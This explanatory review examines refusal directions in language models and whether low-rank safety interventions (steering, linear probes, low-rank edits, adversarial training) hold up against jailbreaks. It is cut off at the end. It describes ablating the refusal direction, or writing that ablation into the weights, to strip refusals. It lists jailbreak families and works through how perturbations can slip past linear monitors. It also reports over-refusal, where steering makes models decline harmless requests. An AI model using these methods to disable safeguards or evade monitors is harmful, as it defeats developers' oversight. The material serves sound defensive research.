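# Whether low-dimensional safety interventions in language models generalise to adversarial inputs outside their subspace

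## What is a low-dimensional safety intervention, and when is an input outside its subspace?

A low-dimensional safety intervention is a change to a language model, or a monitor attached to one, that uses only one or a few of the thousands of directions in the model's internal state. It is usually meant to make the model refuse harmful requests more reliably. Such interventions need little data and often no retraining. They may be weak against adversarial inputs, also called jailbreaks, which people write to get past a model's refusals. Such an input could move the internal state along directions that the intervention does not use.

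A language model's internal state is a set of vectors. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is often between 2,048 and 8,192. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update to each token's vector and adds it on. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and part comes from a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and the running activation that the layers update is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

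Developers take a model trained to continue text and train it further to follow ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. This refusal training rewards certain answers but does not specify where in the network the decision to refuse takes place, so researchers have to look at the activations to find out.

### The refusal direction

Most work on the question starts from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and token position, and subtracted:

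r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This is the difference-in-means vector. Its length is the distance between the two averages, and it points in the direction in which they differ. We write u for this vector scaled to length one.

Addition pushes an activation x towards the harmful average:

x′ = x + r

Directional ablation erases whatever x has along u and leaves the rest alone:

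x′ = x − u(uᵀx)

Here uᵀx is a single number that measures the component of x along u. Arditi and colleagues applied addition at one layer and ablation at every layer, both across all tokens. They ablated at every layer because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back.

They tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), the largest with 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse 100 harmless everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. When asked for the physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying the information could be dangerous. Ablation lowered general benchmark scores by less than 1% on average, but accuracy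 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points.

On this evidence, Arditi and colleagues called the direction necessary for refusal, because refusal largely disappears without it, and sufficient, because adding it makes models refuse harmless requests. They chose the vector from many candidates, one for each layer and token position, by measuring these same two effects on a separate set of instructions. The result therefore shows that such a direction exists, which is how they describe it. They also leave open what the direction represents, which could be harm or danger rather than refusal as such. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) repeated both tests on two newer models and again found one direction enough for safety refusals, but several distinct directions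 worked about equally well, so a direction can be necessary in this sense without being unique.

Ablation also needs a control, since removing any direction disturbs a model a little. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies a behaviour other than refusal, includes one. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions in one split of the data and 44 out of 50 in the other, but the behaviour remained, whereas ablating the fitted direction removed most of it. The same experiments support difference-in-means as an estimator. Difference-in-means directions fitted on two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean identical directions), compared with 0.29 for a regression-based alternative.

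Setting the component along u to zero can degrade a model's performance, because zero may not be a normal value for that component. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, and instead set the component to its average on harmless prompts. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), zeroing the component made one model produce nonsense. Such a model no longer refuses, but it does not help an attacker either, so a falling refusal rate is weak evidence of a successful attack unless someone also checks the answers.

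### From one direction to several

The same operations extend to k directions. Collect them as the columns of a d × k matrix Q, choosing columns of length one that are perpendicular to each other (an orthonormal basis). The product QQᵀ is then a projector: applied to an activation, it returns the part that lies in the span of the k directions. Ablation and addition become

x′ = (I − QQᵀ)x and x′ = x + Qα

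where I is the identity matrix and α lists k strengths, one per direction. With k = 1 and Q = u, the first formula is the ablation given above. Wang and colleagues write the projector in a longer form that also accepts directions at arbitrary angles, but the subspace it removes is the same.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) showed that two directions can be orthogonal without being independent under intervention. Because the layers are nonlinear, ablating one direction early in the network can change how much of an orthogonal direction appears in later layers.

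### Four kinds of intervention

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector. A fixed vector shifts the activations in the same way for every input, including harmless requests, so some designs apply it conditionally. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a detector to determine when to steer towards refusal. This combination cut the success rate of prefix-injection prompts, which tell the model to begin its answer with words of assent, from 98.2% to 3.3% over 600 pooled trials. Steering is low-dimensional because it can move activations only within the span of the few chosen vectors, however strongly it is applied.

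Linear detectors, or probes, read activations without changing them. A probe computes

p = σ(wᵀx + b)

where w is a learned vector, b a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the content is harmful. Geometrically, w is perpendicular to the boundary between "harmful" and "harmless", as *NeuroBreak* (2025) notes; its probes reached 76% accuracy in the shallowest layers and 93% in later ones. Probing began as a way of finding out what information a model holds and where, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces its later use as a live safety monitor. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put a linear probe at the front of a production-grade system. It screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which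 combines a probe with a separate classifier model. The first stage is low-dimensional, but the system as a whole is not.

Low-rank weight edits alter the model permanently. They add the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix W, where B has k columns and A has k rows. This method is commonly called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. The edit depends only on the part of the input in the row space of A, and it changes the output only within the column space of B. Each space has at most k dimensions. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal with a rank-one edit that builds ablation into the weights, but a defender can also use low-rank edits to strengthen refusal.

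The remaining kind is training under internal attack. The developer perturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Yu and colleagues write the goal as

max over θ of the average of [ min over δ in T of z(H + δ) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, H for its activations on a harmful prompt, δ for the perturbation, T for the set of perturbations allowed, and z for a score that rises as refusal becomes more likely relative to compliance. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches T for the worst δ it can find. ReFAT, the method of Yu and colleagues, skips the search and ablates the refusal direction every time, after estimating it afresh in each batch. Only the perturbation is low-dimensional here. The training itself may change the weights in many directions, so that whatever robustness results need not stay within the subspace used to produce it.

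A rank-limited defence, in what follows, is any defence whose edit, detector or training perturbation stays within a subspace of small dimension k.

### Splitting a perturbation

Take a harmful request in plain form and the same request after an attacker has reworked it. Let δ be the activation on the reworked version minus the activation on the plain one, at the same layer and at the last token before the answer. Any such δ splits into exactly two perpendicular parts:

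δ = QQᵀδ + (I − QQᵀ)δ

The perturbation δ splits into QQᵀδ, which lies inside the subspace, and (I − QQᵀ)δ, which lies outside. Their squared lengths add up to the squared length of δ, and the share inside is the fraction of that total that comes from QQᵀδ. Suppose activations had three dimensions and the defence acted on the first two. A perturbation (3, 4, 12) would have an inside part (3, 4, 0), of length 5, and an outside part (0, 0, 12), of length 12. Its total length would be 13, so the share inside would be 25/169, or about 15%. When k = 1, the share inside is the square of the cosine between δ and the refusal direction, so even a cosine of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the squared length outside.

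A perturbation is out-of-subspace when its outside part is not zero. Practically every attack will meet this strict definition, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has on average 1/4,096 of its squared length along any given direction, and natural activations almost never line up exactly with a few vectors estimated from 128 prompts. It is more informative to measure how large the outside part is and whether it contributes to the attack's success.

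Two studies apply the split to ordinary steering vectors, which change a model's persona or behaviour and have no safety purpose. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that, in most models, a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted how much the vector changed attack success. Removing the overlap undid only part of the damage, which suggests that something outside the single direction mattered too. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found more support for the single direction. Subtracting the part of the vector inside a one-dimensional subspace (k = 1) brought attack success below the unsteered model's level in most settings, while using larger subspaces mostly weakened the intended steering effect. The two results are compatible if the leftover harm varies with the model and the vector.

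### Three questions that share the word "outside"

Papers on these defences use "outside" or "out of distribution" for claims that have little to do with one another.

Whether a perturbation is orthogonal to the subspace depends on the layer, the token position, and the method used to estimate Q. A perturbation that is orthogonal to the refusal direction at one layer may suppress that direction a few layers later.

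An attack is unseen if its family was absent from the data used to fit the intervention. In *FineSteer* (2026), a fixed steering vector derived from attacks in ordinary prose struggled against attacks that hide the request in cipher or code. *FineSteer* attributes this to the vector capturing refusal signals for text but not for cipher or code. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes supervised steering as failing on jailbreaks missing from its training set. Neither finding directly measures the angle between the unseen attacks and the intervention's subspace.

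Whether a different direction can switch refusal off is a question about the model's mechanism, and we can answer it with ablation experiments that use no adversarial prompts.

Any of the three can be true without the others. A new role-play template may work entirely by lowering the activation along the known refusal direction, which places the attack inside the subspace. A familiar attack may have a large orthogonal component that reflects only its odd wording. And a model may contain a second direction whose removal disables refusal, even though no text moves the activations that way.

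Confusing failures within the subspace with failures outside it leads to wrong diagnoses. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested steering that makes models refuse fewer harmless requests. The steered models still refused plain harmful requests, but the robustness of Llama-8B-Instruct to jailbreaks fell by 35% to 55%. Attacks that bypass the subspace could explain this drop. So could attacks that push in the same direction as before, because steering against refusal reduces the safety margin within the subspace.

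### Attackers and their methods

The possible perturbations depend on what the attacker can change. A prompt-only attacker sends text and reads replies, so can produce only activations that some sequence of tokens leads to. *Steering Externalities* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker, who neither sees the activations nor controls the steering vector. A white-box attacker has the weights and can add any vector at any layer or ablate any direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) classes steering and ablation attacks as white-box methods that act on activations at run time. A white-box attacker can also write the change into the weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that run-time ablation and the matching weight edit are mathematically equivalent but belong to different threat models, because ablation requires access to the running system, while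 the edit leaves a modified model that anyone can use.

In a mixed case, some attackers use an open model's weights to compute an adversarial prompt and then submit it as ordinary text. They know more about the model than a prompt-only attacker, but their perturbation still has to come from a prompt.

Someone who controls the weights can delete a steering vector or a detector, so only a defence inside the weights is worth testing against them. Conversely, an ablation experiment that removes refusal does not show that a prompt could do the same.

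The attack families that recur in tests of these defences are:

- Optimised suffixes (GCG): a gradient-guided search finds a string, usually unreadable, to append to the request.
- Genetic search (AutoDAN): an algorithm varies and selects whole prompts over many generations.
- Automated rewriting (PAIR, TAP): a second language model rephrases the request in response to the target's replies.
- Human-written templates: role-play and persona framings collected from the internet.
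- Template fuzzing (GPTFuzz): software mutates existing templates to produce new ones.
- Few-shot attacks: the prompt contains invented examples of an assistant complying.
- Cipher and code attacks: the request appears in encoded form or as part of a program.
- Reconstruction attacks: fragments of the request lie scattered through a longer, innocent text.

### How tests score a defence

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Measuring it requires a judge of what counts as harmful, and judges disagree. Arditi and colleagues scored each answer twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and once with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe content. The two scores differed when one model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, politely explained that it is round, an answer that was harmless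 but contained no refusal phrase. They also differed when another model said it could not help and then outlined an answer anyway.

Attack success rate (ASR) depends on test conditions as much as on the judge. On 159 requests from HarmBench, another standard test set, the rank-one edit of Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B an ASR of 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 79.9% without it. Qwen 7B's ASR was 79.2% with its default prompt and 74.8% without it. Many tests are also small. With 100 prompts, the standard error can reach 5 percentage points, so a difference of three or four points between two defences may be noise.

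An adaptive attack is one created specifically against the defended model. The alternative is to replay prompts that worked on another model, often the undefended version of the same one. Replaying prompts favours the defence, because nobody has searched for its weak points. Cunningham and colleagues tested their system against adaptive attacks, with more than 1,700 hours of human attempts. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

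A model can achieve a low ASR by refusing everything, and adding the refusal direction makes it refuse nearly everything. Tests therefore also need to report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones. Wollschläger and colleagues list XSTest, PHTest and OR-Bench as benchmarks for it. In the comparison in *FineSteer*, BiPO, which learns one global steering vector, blocked a very high share of jailbreaks but also wrongly rejected general queries. For a deployed system, the relevant figure is the refusal rate on real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues report as 0.05% for their system and 0.38% for the previous generation.

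## How many directions does refusal occupy?

Besides the direction Arditi and colleagues found, researchers have found several others that can control refusal, but their counts differ. Part of the difference comes from the models they tested. Much of it comes from what they counted, whether directions that each switch refusal on or off, changes that safety training makes to the activations, or kinds of request that a model declines.

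### Many directions that control refusal

A difference-in-means vector depends on the prompts behind the two averages, and it picks up everything in which those prompts differ. Wollschläger and colleagues instead searched for vectors with the right effects. Their method, refusal direction optimisation, leaves the model's weights fixed, starts from a random vector and adjusts it by gradient descent. The search minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

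L = a·L(ablation) + b·L(addition) + c·L(retain)

The first loss is small when the model answers harmful requests with the vector ablated. The second is small when adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests. The third penalises changes that ablation causes in the model's output on harmless requests.

On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating these optimised directions removed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, but lowered TruthfulQA scores less. Gemma 2 2B lost 4.4 points instead of 8.0, and the loss was 40% smaller on average across seven models. The difference-in-means vector therefore seems to contain components that refusal does not need. However, the search still depends partly on the older method, because Wollschläger and colleagues used difference-in-means interventions to generate the target answers and refusals.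 They note that sharing one set of targets may keep the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

They then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. The search finds k perpendicular vectors of length one, b₁ to bₖ, such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. With two vectors it is the quarter-plane between them, and with three it is one octant of a three-dimensional space. The coefficients cannot be negative because moving against a refusal direction weakens refusal.

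The researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating each one separately. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, so each model contains infinitely many refusal directions. The quality of the directions fell as the cone's dimension rose, and in Gemma 2 2B it fell sharply beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported larger cones, possibly because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

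Because the test ablates one direction at a time, a five-dimensional cone means that someone who can edit activations has many directions to choose from, each of which disables refusal on many requests by itself. If the five dimensions were backups for one another, ablating one direction would leave refusal working.

The directions in a cone are not quite interchangeable. For each prompt, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled a few directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. This succeeded more often than running the model the same number of times with a single direction and some randomness in word choice. With more attempts, the randomness mattered more than the choice of direction.

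### When two directions belong to one mechanism

Two perpendicular directions can be stages of the same process. In a hypothetical model with three-dimensional activations, a harmful request produces (3, 1, 12). If the first number is positive, the next layer adds it to the second, which gives (3, 4, 12). The model refuses if the second number is then above 2.

Ablating the first axis leaves (0, 1, 12), so the layer adds nothing and the model complies. Ablating the second axis at every layer leaves (3, 0, 12), and the model again complies. Adding 3 along either axis to a harmless request at (0, 0, 12) makes the model refuse. The two axes are perpendicular and both pass the usual tests for a refusal direction, but the first affects refusal only through the second.

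In real models, Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence between the difference-in-means vector and a refusal direction perpendicular to it, so they proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions v and r meet it if, at every layer,

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v) and cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r)

where x is the activation and the ablation applies throughout the network. In the example, the cosine between the final activation and the second axis is 4/13, or about 0.31. Ablating the first axis lowers it to about 0.08, so the two axes fail the criterion. In practice the search does not demand exact equality. It penalises the squared change in cosine at the last token of harmful instructions.

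Even under this constraint, Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions, each independent of the difference-in-means vector and of those found before it. Success rates fell with each new direction but stayed well above those for random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of the independent directions together worked better, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating difference-in-means vectors from several layers together did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that several directions contribute separately to refusal in that model, although the criterion would miss any dependence that does not affect cosine similarity at the last token.

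### Signals that feed into refusal

Other directions affect refusal because they carry information about the request. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for them by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after further safety training. They trained it to refuse harmful requests disguised by several jailbreak methods, which lowered its average score on StrongREJECT, a measure of how harmful the answers are, from 0.65 to 0.05. At each layer they then fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones:

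x(after) ≈ W·x(before) + b

If training had changed nothing, W would equal the identity matrix I, so W − I describes the change. Singular value decomposition splits W − I into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each explains. Pan and colleagues define effective rank as the smallest number of these directions that together explain a chosen share of the change.

The number of directions, measured by effective rank, depended on the layer and the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, the effective rank was one in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the effective rank kept rising until the last layer.

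At later layers the largest direction predicted refusal accurately, and removing the one at layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's refusals. The smaller directions responded to features typical of jailbreaks. One at layer 14 responded to words that set up a fictional scenario, and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. Pan and colleagues also identified a direction that responded when a prompt combined an imagined scenario with an instruction to begin the answer agreeably, as prompts from PAIR, the automated rewriting attack, often do. When they removed this direction, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but continued to refuse the other attacks.

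These smaller directions partly work through the dominant one. When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of them and left the dominant direction alone, the activation along it changed and the model refused less often. However, their method counts only what the extra training changed. The starting model had already learned to refuse many plainly harmful requests, and if it used a direction for this that the extra training didn't change, the method would miss that direction.

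Harmfulness is another signal of this type. Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents harm or refusal, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat templates put a few fixed tokens between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the model's answer. Without those tokens, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B.

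Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. The first position thus seems to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it. A difference-in-means vector from each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, whose average cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama-2.

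Vectors from different token positions might differ for reasons unrelated to harm or refusal, so the low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself. Zhao and colleagues' behavioural test is more convincing. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If both vectors had only made the model more likely to refuse, they would have had the same effect.

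Both directions can produce refusals without the added question. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in Llama-2 and Qwen2. A count of the directions that induce refusal in Llama-3 would include both, although the harmfulness direction changes how the model assesses the request and the refusal direction acts more directly on the reply.

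### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories. The categories included hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, requests beyond the model's abilities, incomplete questions and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, using at least 32 prompts of each kind per direction.

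Joad and colleagues found that most pairs of directions in Gemma had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety categories clustered together, separately from those about missing information or missing abilities. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly similar across risk categories, while harmfulness directions varied more. The two findings are compatible because Zhao and colleagues' risk categories were all about harm, while many of the large differences that Joad and colleagues found were between harm and other grounds for refusing.

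Steering largely removed these differences. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of each. Steering along almost any of the 11 directions raised refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts, usually above 90%. The direction for incomplete questions was an exception in two models. In Qwen, it gave refusal rates of only 50% on harmful prompts and 47% on harmless ones.

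This test cannot distinguish between directions near the ceiling, because a model that refuses everything scores 50% accuracy whatever made it refuse. At lower steering strengths, where the results are more informative, the directions for non-safety requests needed slightly more strength to reach the ceiling but followed the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The wording of the refusals still varied. The direction for incomplete questions produced brief expressions of confusion, while several safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

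Ablation gave different results. Joad and colleagues measured the share of previously refused prompts that each ablation turned into non-refusals. In Gemma, ablating any single category's direction converted at most 14.1% of these prompts, while ablating a direction computed from prompts in all 11 categories converted 81.1%.

A simple model can account for both results. Suppose each category's direction, scaled to length one, is

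vᵢ = √ρ·c + √(1 − ρ)·wᵢ

where c is a direction common to all categories, and the wᵢ are specific to each category and perpendicular to c and to one another. Any two of these directions then have cosine ρ. Take ρ = 0.5, in the middle of the measured range, and let refusal depend only on c. Adding vᵢ moves the activation along c by 0.71 for each unit of steering strength, and more strength makes up the rest. Ablation has no strength to turn up. Removing vᵢ from an activation that points along c leaves half of the component along c in place. The average of 11 such directions lies much closer to c, and ablating it removes about 92% of that component.

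The real geometry is messier, but the researchers also found direct evidence that refusals in different categories share a common part. Using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features, they found a small core of refusal features that recurred across categories and a longer tail of features specific to particular topics or styles.

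Some of their ablation results are hard to reconcile. They report that ablating the safety direction nearly abolished safety refusals but left many others in place. In the pooled comparison, however, ablating the general safety direction flipped only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, 14.1% in Llama-3 and 12.5% in Qwen. Pooling categories would lower these figures, but probably not by enough to explain them. The mixed direction's effect is more reliable because it was large in all three models.

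### Is ablating one direction enough?

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) ablated the difference-in-means direction in four models and gave each 200 harmful requests. Attack success rose from 1–2.5% to 60–92%. They call such models fail-open, meaning that losing one component leads to unsafe answers even though other refusal features exist.

By contrast, an informal forum study of the Qwen3 family found that ablating one direction was not enough to remove refusal from the 8B and 14B models, but ablating several reduced it. The study used compressed versions of the models and two language models as judges, so its exact rates are less reliable than the difference it found between ablating one direction and several.

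The estimator could explain much of the conflict. Joad and colleagues tested two of the same models as Coalson and Hong, and the table shows both sets of results. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Coalson and Hong counted harmful answers to harmful requests, while Joad and colleagues counted refusals that disappeared across a wider mix of prompts.

| Model | Difference-in-means direction (Coalson and Hong) | Gradient-optimised direction (Coalson and Hong) | Single-category directions (Joad and colleagues) | Mixed direction (Joad and colleagues) |
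|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 66.5% | 63.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3 8B | 92.0% | 93.0% | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% | 93.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 44.0% | 0.0–14.1% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 7B | not tested | not tested | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |

In Llama-3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, researchers would conclude that one direction is insufficient if they tried only the single-category directions, but that one direction removes most refusals if they used a broad mixture of prompts.

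The forum study was exposed to this problem. It grouped harmful prompts by topic, computed a direction for each group, and preferred the directions that were least aligned with the rest. Their cosines were around 0.3. In the simple model above, ablating k such directions together lowers the component along c by the fraction

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, one direction removes 30% of the shared component, five remove 68% and twelve remove 84%. Removing more directions would therefore weaken refusal further even if refusal depended on only one. The improvement from one direction to several therefore does not establish whether Qwen3 has a single refusal direction or many.

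Models also seem to differ. Another informal replication applied one procedure to several models and got compliance of about 96% in Qwen3 1.7B, 80% in Llama 3.1 8B and only 15% in Llama 3.2 3B. Size alone cannot explain that order, and Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Training may matter more. Coalson and Hong note that training a model to reason at length before answering may produce nonlinear refusal mechanisms, but they tested no models trained this way, a group that includes the Qwen3 models.

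The layer from which a direction is taken also matters. In Llama-3 8B, Joad and colleagues took their ablation direction from layer 12 and their steering direction from layer 16, at different token positions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that for many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidate difference-in-means directions had side effects too large for a successful attack. A poorly chosen layer can therefore make a single direction look insufficient when another layer would have yielded a better one.

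In ordinary chat models, ablating one well-estimated direction usually removes most refusals, but often not all. After the difference-in-means direction was ablated, Llama-2 7B still gave no harmful answer to 33.5% of requests, and Gemma 2 9B gave none to 40%. Some of those replies may have been useless answers rather than refusals, because the judge checked only for harmful content.

### Inducing refusal and sustaining it

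A direction induces refusal if adding it makes the model decline harmless requests. It sustains refusal if the model still declines harmful requests after the other refusal directions are removed. Most of the large counts of refusal directions come from testing the first property or from ablating directions one at a time. Neither method shows whether any direction can replace another in producing refusal.

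Coalson and Hong separated the two properties in Llama-3 8B. Over ten rounds, they trained two versions of the model to refuse under ablation, identifying a new refusal direction in each round. They removed only the newest direction when training one version, and every direction found so far when training the other. The two versions looked fairly similar in the addition test, where five of the ten directions in each version pushed compliance with harmless requests below 80% when added alone.

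In the version trained with one direction removed at a time, attack success rose from 0% to 97% as the researchers jointly ablated more of its ten directions. This version had several directions that could start a refusal but almost nothing that could maintain one without them. In the other version, attack success reached only 1% with all ten directions ablated.

Refusal survived the removal of all ten directions, so something outside their span must have been sustaining it. The last five directions were barely active on harmful or harmless prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse through nonlinear operations that a search for directions cannot detect. In such a model, researchers can find far fewer refusal directions than they would have to remove to stop it refusing.

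## What can a rank-limited edit guarantee about perturbations outside its subspace?

To say what a defence guarantees, we need a model of how a perturbation affects refusal. The simplest one assumes that the effect is linear near a given activation. Let m(x) be the safety margin, a score that is positive when the model refuses a harmful request and negative when it complies. Near the activation x of a plainly worded harmful request,

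m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + gᵀδ

where g is the gradient of m, the direction in which the margin rises fastest. The attack succeeds if gᵀδ lowers the margin below zero. Among all perturbations of length ε, the worst one points directly against g and lowers the margin by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g.

### What each edit does to a perturbation

Suppose a defender adds a fixed vector r to every activation. The plain request and the reworked one both move by r, so the difference between them is still δ. The edit raises the margin m by gᵀr, so an attack has to lower m by that much more to succeed. In the linear model, this helps against perturbations in every direction, including those orthogonal to r, because only the total effect on m matters. However, if the gradient is similar for harmless requests, their margins also rise by gᵀr, and the model starts to refuse those whose margins were less than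 gᵀr below zero.

A reset replaces the component inside the subspace with a constant. Writing P for the projector QQᵀ and c for an activation with the desired component,

x′ = (I − P)x + Pc

Directional ablation sets c = 0, but a defender would choose a c typical of refused requests. After the reset, the plain and reworked requests differ by (I − P)δ, the part of the perturbation outside the subspace. The reset removes the part inside, however large it was. Resetting every input would also erase the difference between harmful and harmless requests inside the subspace, so the defender needs a rule for when to reset.

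Adding a perturbation δ to the input x of a linear detector changes its score, wᵀx + b, by wᵀδ. A perturbation orthogonal to w therefore leaves the score unchanged, which can help or hurt the defender. If the detector flags the plain request as harmful, it will also flag a reworked version that differs only in directions orthogonal to w. But a detector meant to recognise the attack's wording will miss an attack that changes the input only in directions orthogonal to w.

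An attacker who faces both the model's refusal and a detector must lower two scores at once. Suppose each score is 2, and the refusal direction g and the detector direction w both have length one. The shortest perturbation that brings both scores to zero has length 2 if g and w are the same, and 2.83 if they are perpendicular. In this example, a detector that uses the same direction as refusal adds no protection.

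### How much of the gradient lies outside

After a reset, the worst effect of a perturbation of length ε is

ε‖(I − P)g‖

If s is the share of g's squared length inside the subspace, this equals ε‖g‖√(1 − s). The defence holds when the margin after the reset exceeds this value. The number of directions, k, affects this value only through s. A subspace of k random directions contains k/d of g's squared length on average, while a single direction along g contains all of it.

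As an illustration, take d = 4,096, ‖g‖ = 1, ε = 10 and a margin of 2 after the reset.

| Share of g's squared length inside the subspace | Worst leftover effect | Does the defence hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | no |
| 67% | 5.7 | no |
| 90% | 3.2 | no |
| 95% | 2.24 | no |
| 99% | 1.0 | yes |

The break-even point is reached when the subspace contains 96% of g's squared norm. A defender who chose directions at random would need more than 3,900 of the 4,096 to reach it. A single direction would be enough only if its cosine with g exceeded 0.98.

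Estimation error could use up that tolerance. Suppose two estimates of the same direction had a cosine of 0.82, as in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. If g lay along one and the defence used the other, the share of g inside the defence's subspace would be 67% and the worst leftover effect 5.7. That study did not examine refusal, for which the error may be smaller or larger. A developer with access to the weights can compute g by backpropagation and measure s directly, which is more informative than counting directions.

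A fixed vector could also withstand the worst perturbation in this example, but it would have to raise the margin from 2 to more than 10. The model would then refuse every harmless request with a margin between −8 and 0.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

A perturbation in a random direction is usually almost orthogonal to g. If all directions are equally likely, its effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε‖g‖/√d, which is 10/64, or about 0.16, in the example. A margin of 2 is almost 13 standard deviations away, so the model would pass practically any number of random tests even without a defence. The worst perturbation of the same length, however, has 64 times the effect of a typical one.

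*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) compares random and optimised shifts to embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, as ways to make the model's answers safer. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and 2,000 adversarially framed harmful prompts. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 218 answers from the undefended model. RESTA, a defence that adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a majority vote over several noisy copies, reduced this to 199. Optimising the shift for each prompt reduced it to zero.

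The comparison favours the optimised shifts, because the same classifier guided the optimisation and scored the results. The search also stopped as soon as an answer scored low enough, and for this model a direction estimated from one random sample worked about as well as one estimated from 32 samples. Some of the optimised shifts' advantage may therefore come from repeated attempts.

Saglam and Kalogerias also reversed the search to look for shifts that would make answers harmful, but it did not produce meaningfully harmful answers. They partly blame their method of estimating the slope, which relies on small random probes that hardly change the score of an answer that is already safe. A search of this kind can fail even if a harmful direction exists.

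### One gradient, many attack directions

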